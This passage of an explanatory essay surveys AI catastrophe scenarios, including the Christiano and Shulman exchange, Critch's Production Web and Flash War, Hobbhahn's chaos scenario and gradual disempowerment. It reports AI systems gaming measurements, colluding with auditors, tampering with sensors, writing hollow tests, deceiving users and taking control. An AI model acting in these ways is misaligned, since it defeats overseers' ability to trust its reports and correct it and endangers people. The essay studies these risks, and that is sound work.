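Readers of the post could conclude that hardly anyone gets hurt. An article in Vox summarised part I as a story of human irrelevance rather than extinction. It also treated influence-seeking as skill at persuading people, as when a founder persuades investors to back a company.

Carl Shulman argued in a comment that Christiano's gentle phrasing systematically misled readers. In his view, any effective army would consist of machines by the time of these events, so AI systems in conflict with people would control military force that people could not overcome, even if they united. Shulman wanted the stories to make clear that "influence" included this force.

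Christiano accepted much of this for part II. He agreed that Vox had misread him, called control of the military a central example of influence, and conceded that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He still thought people would lose before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose. He also worried that talk of robot armies makes alignment sound like the problem of stopping AI from killing people, which he considers the easier part.

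They disagreed more about part I. Christiano thought developers could probably prevent killing by rewarding actions that lead to videos people find acceptable. The videos would still look fine after people had lost control. Shulman pointed out that Christiano himself had written about AI systems that get good videos by tampering with the camera. Christiano replied that most such schemes would pass through stages that a weaker AI could recognise, so the defence would break down only late. He granted that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later. He also called the end of part I misleading, because it describes human values surviving as one force among many while civilisation spreads through the stars.

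Shulman doubted that the slow drift could last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to correct the drift, and people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. He could imagine a middle ground in which AI systems controlled some countries, such as the United States and China, while people still controlled the AI in others, such as Japan. If Shulman is right, part I describes a short period before either recovery or takeover, and it seems gentle partly because it stops early.

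### The 2021 story

Christiano wrote a fuller version of the measurement story in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), posted after Critch's account of processes that continue whichever agents carry them out. He made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected. He guessed that the story was around the 10th to 20th percentile on each.

In this story, AI runs factories, investment funds and much of the military. People can no longer judge its plans, so they judge it by results. An AI adviser puts a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme because the balance keeps rising. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors to report sales that never happened. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications that would have revealed the loss.

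People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems for any fraud discovered later, auditing the auditors, and adding satellites and hundreds of cameras. These measures work. When drones become able to rob and kidnap people without anyone knowing who sent them, new rules make the attacks traceable. But nobody understands the rules, and the only evidence that they work is that nobody seems to be dying. Some AI watchdogs always raise alarms they can't explain, and others always report that all is well.

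Finally, the machines take over the sensors too fast for people to notice and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who might interfere.

This is the camera tampering that Shulman had asked about. It also blurs the difference between the two parts of the 2019 post. The machines in the 2021 story want only what training taught them to want, which is for the world to look good, and they seize power because that guarantees it. In a later comment, Christiano went further and described catastrophic versions of part I as a form of misaligned power-seeking, which he considered the main way the problem becomes permanent. Bad proxies can explain how people lose control without any AI wanting power, but on Christiano's view they don't fully explain why people never regain control.

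Christiano writes that, for a time, people in the story still understand enough to shut the automated economy down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. An agreement between the United States and China could have prevented the catastrophe, so the story depends on a failure to coordinate as well as on bad measures. He guessed that the change from a slightly strange world to explosive AI progress would take between 3 and 30 years, and set the story near the fast end. A slower change would be much less frightening because people would have longer to find solutions. He also doubted that society would be as competent as the story assumes, and thought it might collapse earlier amid open fraud and theft.

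### What later work has added

Researchers have since documented the first step of the measurement argument on a small scale. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) discusses 2,243 recorded runs in which coding agents satisfied an automatic check with hollow code. It also describes a similar problem with software tests, which usually accompany good code because careful programmers tend to write them. An AI system told to add tests can write ones that pass without improving the code. Both tricks resemble the longer report form, but researchers recognised them, so these cases are weak evidence of whether people could keep up with subtler ones.

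According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), the same flaw in a scoring rule can do damage whether developers adjust a model's weights, pick the best-scoring of many answers or rewrite its instructions. A rule that rewards length produces longer answers in all three cases, even if nothing in the process understands the flaw. This supports the claim that the failure described in part I can happen without scheming.

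*Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) gives examples from ordinary institutions, such as hospitals that pursue patient satisfaction instead of accurate diagnosis, usually without malice. These examples support Baumann's objection as much as Christiano's argument, because hospitals have had this problem without AI and people still run them.

The theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers an AI agent that maximises a proxy containing limited information about what people want. A sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical number of bits of that information. But however little information people can supply, some proxy would let a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present situation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that stronger optimisation doesn't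 always make results worse.

If the theorem describes real systems, repairing proxies can't keep up with increasingly capable AI, but limiting what the AI can do might work. A police department could accept weaker software for that reason, but a company would find it harder to do so if its rivals were using the stronger version.

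## How could competing firms or states cause a catastrophe none of them chose?

A company may know that its software is optimizing a bad proxy and keep using it anyway, because rivals would gain if it stopped. Christiano uses this competitive pressure to explain why people in his stories don't stop. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, makes it his main subject in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He asks readers to worry less about which AI system goes wrong, or how fast, and more about processes that tend to produce the same outcome regardless of who carries out the steps.

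### A walk to a restaurant

Critch calls such a process a *robust agent-agnostic process* (RAAP). His first example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler hurries to catch up. The process is *robust* because it continues after a disturbance to one participant. Different people may lead at different times, but whoever is in front tends to choose the route and whoever is behind tends to follow. The process is *agent-agnostic* because it hardly matters which person is in which position.

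Critch suspects that aligning or shutting down one AI system or one company would not avert some processes that could end in human extinction, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which all the companies operate. Similarly, keeping one friend away from a restaurant may be harder than talking the whole group out of going.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats this as essentially the same idea as structural risk. Critch thinks his term adds something, because earlier writers on structural risk gave little attention to what keeps such a process running. He also warns against treating the processes as agents with aims. He doesn't think they are all bad. For example, he endorses a proposed competitive market in AI regulation because it might keep protecting people as the technology changes.

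The walkers in the restaurant example all want dinner, but the companies in Critch's later economic stories can end up with an outcome that none of them wants. A company that does something different from the others loses money until it conforms or closes.

### The Production Web

In the Production Web story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and several technology companies use it to build assistants for managers. The software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff and resolve some of their conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at various levels, sometimes even chief executives.

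Companies that make little use of the management software fall behind, which pushes them to use it more. The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, and they increasingly trade with one another. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities team up with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything if they have materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together these companies can operate without input from outside. One of them develops an assistant for engineers that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

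Meanwhile, oversight weakens. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail. Competition law judges companies largely by how well consumers do, so it is almost impossible to bring a legal case while goods are cheap and plentiful. Even the board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

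Each company acts roughly as if it wanted to maximise production in its industry. Its actual objective is encoded in a huge, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned during the early software boom. By the time it is certain that these objectives leave out long-term human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the facilities are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have any reason to keep people happy. They gradually use up or ruin farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines can do without, and people die out.

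Critch and Russell (2023) retell the story in *TASRA* with a less certain ending. They classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable, and place the Production Web under "diffusion of responsibility", where no company, army or other unified group is primarily accountable for the technology. In their version, life improves in almost every country before a turning point that hardly anyone notices. People then have to agree on when and how to stop the companies by force. The outcomes range from a shutdown that brings decades of hardship and possibly famine to people fighting the companies or dying before they can organise a defence.

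Two comparisons support the idea that people could become unable to stop something they built. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. The fossil-fuel industry, which people created, is now very hard to shut down or even regulate. Critch and Russell attribute this to oil companies' interference with regulators. That makes the industry an imperfect model for an agentless story, because executives chose to interfere and their opponents could name them.

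### Three versions with the same ending

Critch tells the slow story three times in his 2021 post. The version above is 1a. In 1b, the first product is a coding assistant, which replaces engineers and sometimes chief technology officers. Companies use it to build negotiating software before one of them develops an automated manager. In 1c, banks and governments do more to keep up.

| Version | What companies automate first | How they handle money | What governments do |
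|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Switch from banks to digital currencies | Audit the companies but learn little |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | As in 1a |
| 1c | Management | Use banks that have automated themselves | Demand detailed reports, then loosen the rules under pressure from other countries |

The governments in 1c require companies to explain how their spending will benefit society. Some countries relax the rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax theirs or lose importance. When people ask officials to shut the companies down, the officials find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

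In all three versions, automation increases, humans lose all control, and humanity finally goes extinct. Critch argues that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, as long as they eventually do.

The three versions illustrate robustness but don't test it, because Critch wrote them all and changed the order of events while keeping the competitive pressure and the ending the same. *AI 2027* does nearly the reverse, keeping the world the same and changing one vote. A harder test of Critch's claim would be a version with weaker competitive pressure, for instance because the largest economies reach an early agreement on what companies may automate. If that story still ended in extinction, the process would be robust in a stronger sense than Critch has shown.

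### What keeps the process going

Critch reasons that a robust process probably has a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room cools. In the Production Web, competitive pressure is that mechanism. A company that keeps its human managers works more slowly and charges more, so it either automates or loses its customers to companies that have. Either way, the economy becomes more automated, and the next company to hesitate has even faster rivals.

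According to Critch and Russell, automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can close deals faster, so a company with human negotiators may struggle to buy from suppliers as well as to sell.

An observer who understands the loop can predict some things without knowing the details. For example, if they knew companies were under pressure to produce faster, they could expect them to replace slow human steps, even if they couldn't tell whether managers or engineers would be replaced first.

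Critch and Russell also describe a smaller loop that needs no advanced AI. A free algorithm estimates from public information whether a person is likely to be arrested in the next year, and employers use it to reject applicants. Some rejected applicants can't find work and steal to get by. The police use the algorithm too, so they investigate more unemployed people and arrest more of them. News of these arrests feeds back into the algorithm and raises its estimates. Employers and police are therefore helping to make the forecasts they act on come true. Courts try to ban the algorithm but have trouble building a case against the use of public information.

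It is much less clear how strong such a loop would be across a whole economy. A reviewer of Critch's post called it one of the most important pieces on AI catastrophe, but objected that in these stories much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Real companies with enough money or market power can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a business that replaces its staff. The reviewer expected that more detailed scenarios could answer most of these objections.

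Competition can also raise safety standards. Critch counts a race to the bottom on safety standards as a RAAP, but he cites policy research that found precedents for races to the top and the middle, and that predicts competition will work differently across industries. For example, if customers would leave an airline after one crash caused by its software, competition would hurt an airline that automated too early.

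Even a strong market loop is only part of the explanation. Critch and Russell summarise the Production Web in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who adopt it.
2. Competition leads institutions to hand control to AI gradually, so that they can work faster and trade with others that work fast.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow down or stop.
4. Once the automated companies can supply one another, they have no economic reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

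Competition among companies explains the second step. The story depends equally on the third, which is a political failure. In version 1c, Critch attributes this failure to countries competing for business. But countries have sometimes agreed to limit a shared danger. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

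### Two explanations of the same extinction

Critch explains the Production Web in two ways. In his agent-focused explanation, many agents caused the catastrophe, and none was primarily responsible. In his agent-agnostic explanation, the cause was competition to produce more, which first excluded people from control of the world and then drove them extinct.

Critch considers the agents' preferences and the competition between them to be complementary explanations, like a chemist's and a biologist's descriptions of the human body. A complete record of every company's decisions would show how the management software got into each office, but it might not show why companies that refused the software kept disappearing. Competitive pressure explains that, but not what the AI systems were trying to achieve, which affects whether highly productive companies go on feeding people. Critch thinks there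 are useful remedies for both the preferences and the competition.

Some readers rejected this balance. A second reviewer agreed that important problems can arise without anyone's agency, but thought that the biggest ones involve it and that the post distracted from them. Others questioned whether the Production Web could happen at all if each company's AI did what its owners wanted.

### The fast version

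The flash economy is version 1d of the Production Web. Critch included fast stories partly because machines make more of the decisions in them, so a computer scientist can specify what happens more completely.

On the first day, CoinMart, the company behind the free bargaining software, also launches a digital currency. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software and make deals through self-executing contracts. Dozens exist by day 60. They find business opportunities online, introduce the parties by email and take a share of the profits. Better bargaining software would earn them more, so most soon start trading for computing power to develop it.

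By day 90, many DAOs can predict and influence human institutions extremely reliably. Some run anonymous news sites that leak selected true information about companies to make them more willing to deal with DAOs. Others arrange to build mines, factories and robots. One buys control of large property companies and gives away solar-powered houses, first 10,000 a day, then 100,000. Homeowners who might oppose the scheme because it lowers house prices receive free cars and yachts. A few officials worry, but governments are slow to act against something that seems to be making everyone better off.

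Early in the second year, a DAO brokers a deal to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some national leaders to pressure them to comply. Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and builds five more a day until it runs out of materials. With unlimited materials, one factory could become roughly 280,000 in a week. The three DAOs divide the planet between them to avoid a war, and people lose the resources they need to live, as in the slow versions.

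This version involves far more deliberate strategy. The DAOs manipulate the news, buy off opponents and threaten heads of state, much as Agent-4 and its successor manage people in *AI 2027*. The story still fits the definition of agentless, because no DAO sets out to exterminate anyone and stopping one would leave the others. But Critch relies on a lot of scheming to get through the early stages in months, while in the slow versions ordinary purchasing decisions bring about most of the same changes over years.

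### The Flash War

Military competition could also produce a result that neither side wants. In Critch's Flash War, countries A and B each develop AI to monitor foreign arsenals, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of autonomous weapons, hoping to deter an attack. In version 1a, retaliation is automatic and total, and a malfunction in country A's system starts a war that kills everyone.

In version 1b, people monitor the systems, and their governments have publicly instructed them to retaliate with everything they have if an attack appears to be under way. Country A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information, with the same result. Critch argues that both versions involve the same process, deterring major threats with major threats, whether a person or a machine carries out the last step.

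A Cold War false alarm suggests that it can matter a great deal who carries out that step. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US military policy on autonomous weapons, described it on the 80,000 Hours podcast. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, knew that the satellites were new and might not work, and he thought it made no sense to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Radar operators told him they saw nothing. He put the odds of a real attack at about even, and reported a malfunction. Scharre doubts that an automated system would have departed from its instructions as Petrov did. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, suggested that today's language models might be able to reason through such a situation as he had.

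Deterrence gives governments a reason to leave officers less room for judgment. Scharre explains that an enemy may take more risks if it suspects a president's launch order might not get through. Governments also have only minutes to respond to a warning, because an incoming strike could destroy many of their missiles on the ground. And they worry about falling behind a faster opponent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, who had recently been US deputy defence secretary, as saying that America would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their speed. Two governments could sincerely hold that position and still both automate if each wrongly believed the other had started.

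In December 2025, 118 countries voted for the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands continued human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. According to the United Nations, the nine countries that voted against it included the United States, Russia, Britain and France. Version 1b of the Flash War might satisfy the resolution's wording because people make the final decision, even though their orders leave them almost nothing to decide.

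Better sensors would make either version less likely. Suppose, for illustration, that a false alarm has a 1% chance of starting a war in any given year. The chance of at least one such war in 50 years is about 40%. A system ten times as reliable would reduce it to about 5% if nothing else changed. But the two countries would still distrust each other and have no way to call off an escalation, so any remaining error could be fatal. They might also trust the improved system enough to remove more of the human checks.

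Some improvements in sensing could make war more likely. A country feels safe from a first strike if it can hide enough weapons to retaliate. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe analysts' fears that AI will help states locate previously secure missiles and submarines. A government that expected to lose its weapons in a crisis would be under pressure to use them first, even if it only wanted to defend itself. This could happen without any AI system malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that it remains to be seen how plausible this is. Critch's two countries begin by watching each other's arsenals, so the equipment that warns them of an attack could also help them find targets.

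Scharre used the term "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018), three years before Critch's post, comparing such a war to the sudden stock-market crashes that trading algorithms cause. Regulators can halt trading in a stock when its price moves too fast, but he points out that armies have no equivalent. A slower war would give peacemakers more time, though Critch thinks it could still end in extinction if each side reluctantly kept building robots to kill the other's citizens.

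### Catastrophe through chaos

In each of Critch's stories, an identifiable process leads to disaster. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research instead describes a period in which so many things could go wrong at once that nobody can say in advance which will. This is his median scenario if a catastrophe happens, but he thinks AI development could also go very well. His default scenario used to be close to Christiano's 2019 stories, with scheming by AI systems playing a larger part from an earlier stage.

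Hobbhahn assumes that developers can align AI well enough to make it enormously valuable but don't know how to align superintelligence reliably. Getting from that valuable AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, which leaves people a lot of influence but puts them under severe pressure. At least three developers are within six months of one another, and their discoveries leak as researchers change jobs. Their AI agents regularly deceive users and try to switch off safeguards, but no incident is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of using them. The army and the companies each have partial control of the technology, and neither has a plan for superintelligence.

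Five dangers then become serious at about the same time. Countries may go to war over a lead in AI, or somebody may use AI to create a pandemic. A company may seize power after growing too strong for any government to control, or a country may seize power over its rivals. A misaligned AI may take over. Hobbhahn compares the situation to a powder keg and expects at least one of these disasters to happen. Everyone can plausibly blame someone else. A company can say it had to keep up with another country, and an official can say the army would never have allowed a pause.

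Competition makes all five dangers worse, but unlike in the Production Web, it doesn't lead to one particular ending. A government that prevented the war would still have to deal with the pandemic, the two seizures of power and the rogue AI. Most of these endings also involve a deliberate act by a person, a government or an AI system, so they fall outside the strict definition of an agentless story. As in an agentless story, though, preventing any single act might not be enough. Hobbhahn finds his own scenario unsatisfying for this reason. He would prefer to identify one component that mattered much more than the rest, so that people could work backwards from it and concentrate on a few problems.

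## How could the economy, culture and the state stop depending on people?

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their co-authors argue that institutions look after people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and that AI could end that need. Their argument provides a candidate for the decisive component that Hobbhahn was looking for, and extends Critch's point about the companies in the Production Web to governments and culture.

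Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and buying, and partly because the systems rely on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems rely less on people, both of these influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
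4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. In the extreme case they could not keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and his co-authors call an institution "aligned" to the extent that it gives people what they want. They don't claim that today's institutions are just or work well for everyone.

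### Why institutions serve people

*Explicit* alignment happens when people steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving to a cause. *Implicit* alignment comes from institutions' dependence on people. For example, a government that wants a strong economy needs healthy, educated workers, so it may build schools and hospitals even if its leaders care little about the people who use them.

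People tend to overlook implicit alignment because nobody has ever lived without it. Even the regimes that committed history's worst crimes needed human soldiers, officials and farmers, which left people some influence. Regimes that couldn't meet their people's basic needs eventually collapsed.

The two kinds of alignment are harder to separate than their names suggest. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott works only if the customers have money. Even an election depends on officials and soldiers who might refuse to serve a government that ignored the result. If AI removed the need for people, they could keep all their formal rights but achieve much less with them.

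### The economy

Farmers, shippers and baristas provide coffee in return for pay, and their customers buy it with money they earn from work. To show how much the economy depends on people, Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour has received around 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century and that consumer spending accounts for around 70%. If AI did most of the work, people would no longer get their money mainly from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

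Competition pushes companies to automate, as in Critch's stories, but they also have other reasons to do so. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must give their staff safe conditions and pay them a minimum wage and social security contributions, but they have few such obligations when they use software. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to study accounting, and a company that agrees has little reason to train accountants. The resulting shortage then gives companies another reason to automate the work.

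Early adopters wouldn't feel they were losing anything. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes politicians whose AI advisers help them win elections and a financial firm whose AI outperforms human traders. Their success encourages rivals to copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

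Wages might not give much warning either. In a simple model that Kulveit and his co-authors adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over a growing share of tasks until none are left for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. One explanation is that AI makes the work it takes over cheaper and more plentiful, which at first raises the value of the tasks still done by people. Eventually so few of those tasks remain that competition among workers drives wages down.

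The change could also be sudden in some industries. The economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) allows for two patterns. In one, companies steadily reduce the share of people they employ as AI improves. In the other, teams that mix people and AI have no advantage, so human companies remain until all-AI production becomes cheaper and then are replaced all at once. As AI systems get better at coordinating, an economy could move from the first pattern to the second, with unemployment rising slowly and then jumping.

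Recent American figures seem to support the idea that workers are becoming less important. Labour's share fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest on record, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level* (2026). EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a speech in which the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. These figures cover a different part of the economy from the 60% in the paper, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the stability Kulveit and his co-authors describe depends partly on the measure.

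AI cannot have caused most of this fall. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share had already been between about 54% and 57% for most of the period since 2010. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who says that even the recent gains in American productivity predate AI.

Consumer spending has also held up better than wages. It is still about 70% of GDP, partly because rising asset prices have made households wealthier and partly because people are saving less (McGeever, 2026, *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low*). An economy could therefore keep serving human customers for some time after it stopped needing their work, as long as those customers owned assets.

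Kulveit and his co-authors doubt that ownership would protect people for long. They point to the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution with great wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and did not starve, so the example shows only that owners can lose influence during rapid growth, not that they would lose their livelihood.

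### Culture

By culture, Kulveit and colleagues mean beliefs, practices and values as well as art and media. They describe these as competing for people to adopt them, much as organisms compete to survive. Some, such as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses. Even these have a limit, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually runs out of them, or their community loses out to a healthier one.

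That limit holds only while ideas need people to spread them. If AI systems write stories, pass them on and choose which ones to recommend, a story can succeed by being easy for AI to understand and reproduce. An ideology could also survive the ruin of its human followers if enough AI systems kept repeating it.

A small early example began in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, journalists wrote about them, and companies then trained later models on text that included these posts and articles. With a few lines of prompting, users could get even an unrelated model from Meta to behave like Sydney. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney interesting. The case shows that a pattern of behavior can pass from one AI system to another through the internet, but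 it does not yet show that such a pattern can spread widely without human interest.

AI could also make culture change faster. People have slowly learned to distrust spam and online propaganda, and Kulveit and his co-authors compare this distrust to antibodies. An AI system that tests thousands of messages a day might find persuasive ones much faster than people learn to resist them. This could happen even if the system were only trying to please its audience.

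AI can start influencing culture while people are still creating it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If writers who use an AI assistant produce more than writers who don't, and the assistant subtly changes the values in their work, the changed values will spread even though a person approved every page.

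Kulveit and his co-authors don't say that one system has to fail before the others, but *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the starting point. People form their values through culture and use those values to govern the economy and the state, so a distorted culture leads to distorted politics and regulation. To show that this is already happening, the paper makes the sweeping claim that recommendation algorithms have shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, citing only one work, from 2014.

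Culture also makes it harder to say what alignment means, because it shapes what people want. The January abstract refers to implicit alignment with human "interests", but the abstract of *Position*, the version for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses "preferences" instead (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). If AI taught people to be content with very little influence, institutions could completely satisfy their preferences. The January paper acknowledges that culture largely determines preferences, but argues that one can still compare cultures by how they affect people's welfare. That seems right, but then people's reported satisfaction isn't enough to show whether they have lost something important.

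### The state

Governments have historically needed citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and fight wars. Kulveit and his co-authors draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed states to become more responsive. States that need skilled workers have a reason to fund schools, and those that need motivated soldiers have a reason to extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under autocratic rule and became democracies about two generations later.

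AI could weaken this dependence in three areas, most directly in taxation. If AI systems produce most of a country's wealth, the government can fund itself by taxing the profits they generate and has less need for productive citizens.

The state also depends on people for force. Soldiers and police come from the population, so a government that treats people badly enough risks a mutiny. Individuals can also refuse an order, or doubt a warning as Stanislav Petrov did. An automated force under the government's control wouldn't refuse, and AI surveillance might let the government stop a protest before it began. Governments could want such a force simply because it is cheaper, or because a rival state already has one.

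The law also depends on people. Judges and officials use their own judgment when they apply a rule, which softens rules that would be cruel or absurd in a particular case. If AI drafts and interprets legislation, that judgment could be lost. Laws could also become too complicated for people to understand without AI, so citizens would depend on it to find out what rights they have.

Kulveit and his co-authors compare such governments to *rentier states*, which get most of their income from sources such as oil. Because these states rely less on taxes, their citizens are less involved in politics, and the state can use its income to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal. *Position* (2026), a proposal to tax the use of AI, makes the same comparison but says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil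 has paid for extensive public services. These two countries are better evidence that a state can keep its citizens fairly comfortable while giving them little say.

Oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remains one. A democracy that grew rich from AI might also stay democratic. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that didn't need its citizens for any of these things.

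### Losing influence with or without losing a livelihood

Kulveit and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative disempowerment*, people may live well but have less and less influence over what happens. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can't reliably meet their basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
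| Economy | People grow richer, but AI systems direct most resources | People can't afford enough land, energy or food |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins, while AI makes most of what people read and watch | Culture becomes incomprehensible, or AI uses people as pawns in disputes they don't understand |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to decide and to write the laws | The state protects itself and treats people as a threat or a nuisance |

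People could grow richer even as the economy comes to depend on them less. Suppose people spend $70 in a $100 economy. Over some years the economy grows tenfold, to $1,000, while people's spending doubles to $140. If prices stay the same, people can buy twice as much as before, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 14%, and most companies now make their money by selling to AI systems.

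Prices might also change. AI systems and people need some of the same things, such as land and electricity, and an AI business can outbid a farmer for a field if it would make more money from it than the farmer would. If the price of food and housing tripled, the people in the example could buy less of both even though their incomes had doubled, though entertainment might be almost free. Supply chains for goods people use could also shrink as producers moved to more profitable customers.

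Kulveit and his co-authors use many Indigenous peoples of North America as an example of relative disempowerment in culture. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate work and share it more widely, yet their cultures remain marginal within modern states, so a culture can thrive and still lack influence. The example also involves conquest by people who wanted the land, which makes it weak evidence on whether the same position could arise without anyone intending it.

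Relative disempowerment may not be a disaster in itself. 80,000 Hours points out that some versions could look like a utopia, in which benevolent AI systems run society and people are happy. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that people would still have lost the power to direct resources towards the future they wanted. They would also have little protection if the systems later treated them worse.

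### Paying everyone an income

Kulveit and his co-authors accept that taxing the companies that own AI and sharing out the money could protect people's incomes. But they worry that this would make people more dependent on the government just as the government came to need them less.

Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and pays $15,000 in tax, which leaves her $35,000. AI then replaces her. The government pays her $35,000 a year from a tax on the AI company that does her work, so she has as much to spend as before.

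| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Her income after tax | $35,000 | $35,000 |
| What she pays the government | $15,000 | Nothing |
| What the government pays her | Nothing | $35,000 |
| Effect on the budget if she leaves the country | Loses $15,000 | Saves $35,000 |

When she had a job, the government had a financial reason to keep her healthy, productive and willing to stay. Now it would save money if she left. She and her neighbours can't protest by withholding tax, because they pay none, but the government can threaten to stop the payments she receives.

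Redistribution moves the task of looking after people from the economy to the state, which is itself under pressure to drift away from serving people. Kulveit and his co-authors call this *shifting the burden*, and they see the same problem in other remedies. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content also gains power over what they may read and say. Giving voters more direct control over the government might restrain it, but leaves it more exposed if AI has already changed what voters believe.

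The worker still has a vote, and that could be enough to protect them. In many democracies, pensioners receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians compete for their support. This shows that explicit alignment can protect a group whose labour the state doesn't need. It is less clear whether it could protect a whole population in that position, because pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old and whose cooperation the state needs.

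The argument shows that a payment the government can withdraw leaves people in a weaker position than a wage of the same size. An income that people held as property might protect them better, though it would still depend on a state willing to enforce their claim. The argument doesn't show that redistribution is a mistake, and Kulveit and his co-authors include taxes on AI revenue among their remedies.

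Failures might also spread through these links between systems. Kulveit and his co-authors cite the tobacco industry as a precedent, because it spent decades using its profits to influence governments and public attitudes. An AI company could do the same to get looser rules, which would increase its profits.

### Why people might not recover

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people lose meaningful influence over important decisions and also permanently lose any realistic means of getting it back. Automation alone satisfies neither condition. A country could let AI run its hospitals and courts and still be able to reverse that decision.

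People disagree widely about how likely a permanent loss is. Kulveit and his co-authors quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain about the likelihood. *Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual loss assume uninterrupted technological progress, though resistance might interrupt it.

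Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a reason why recovery might become impossible. "Policy myopia" is the habit of attending to visible emergencies and neglecting slower dangers. The paper considers this habit in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, and with information systems that promote whatever holds people's attention.

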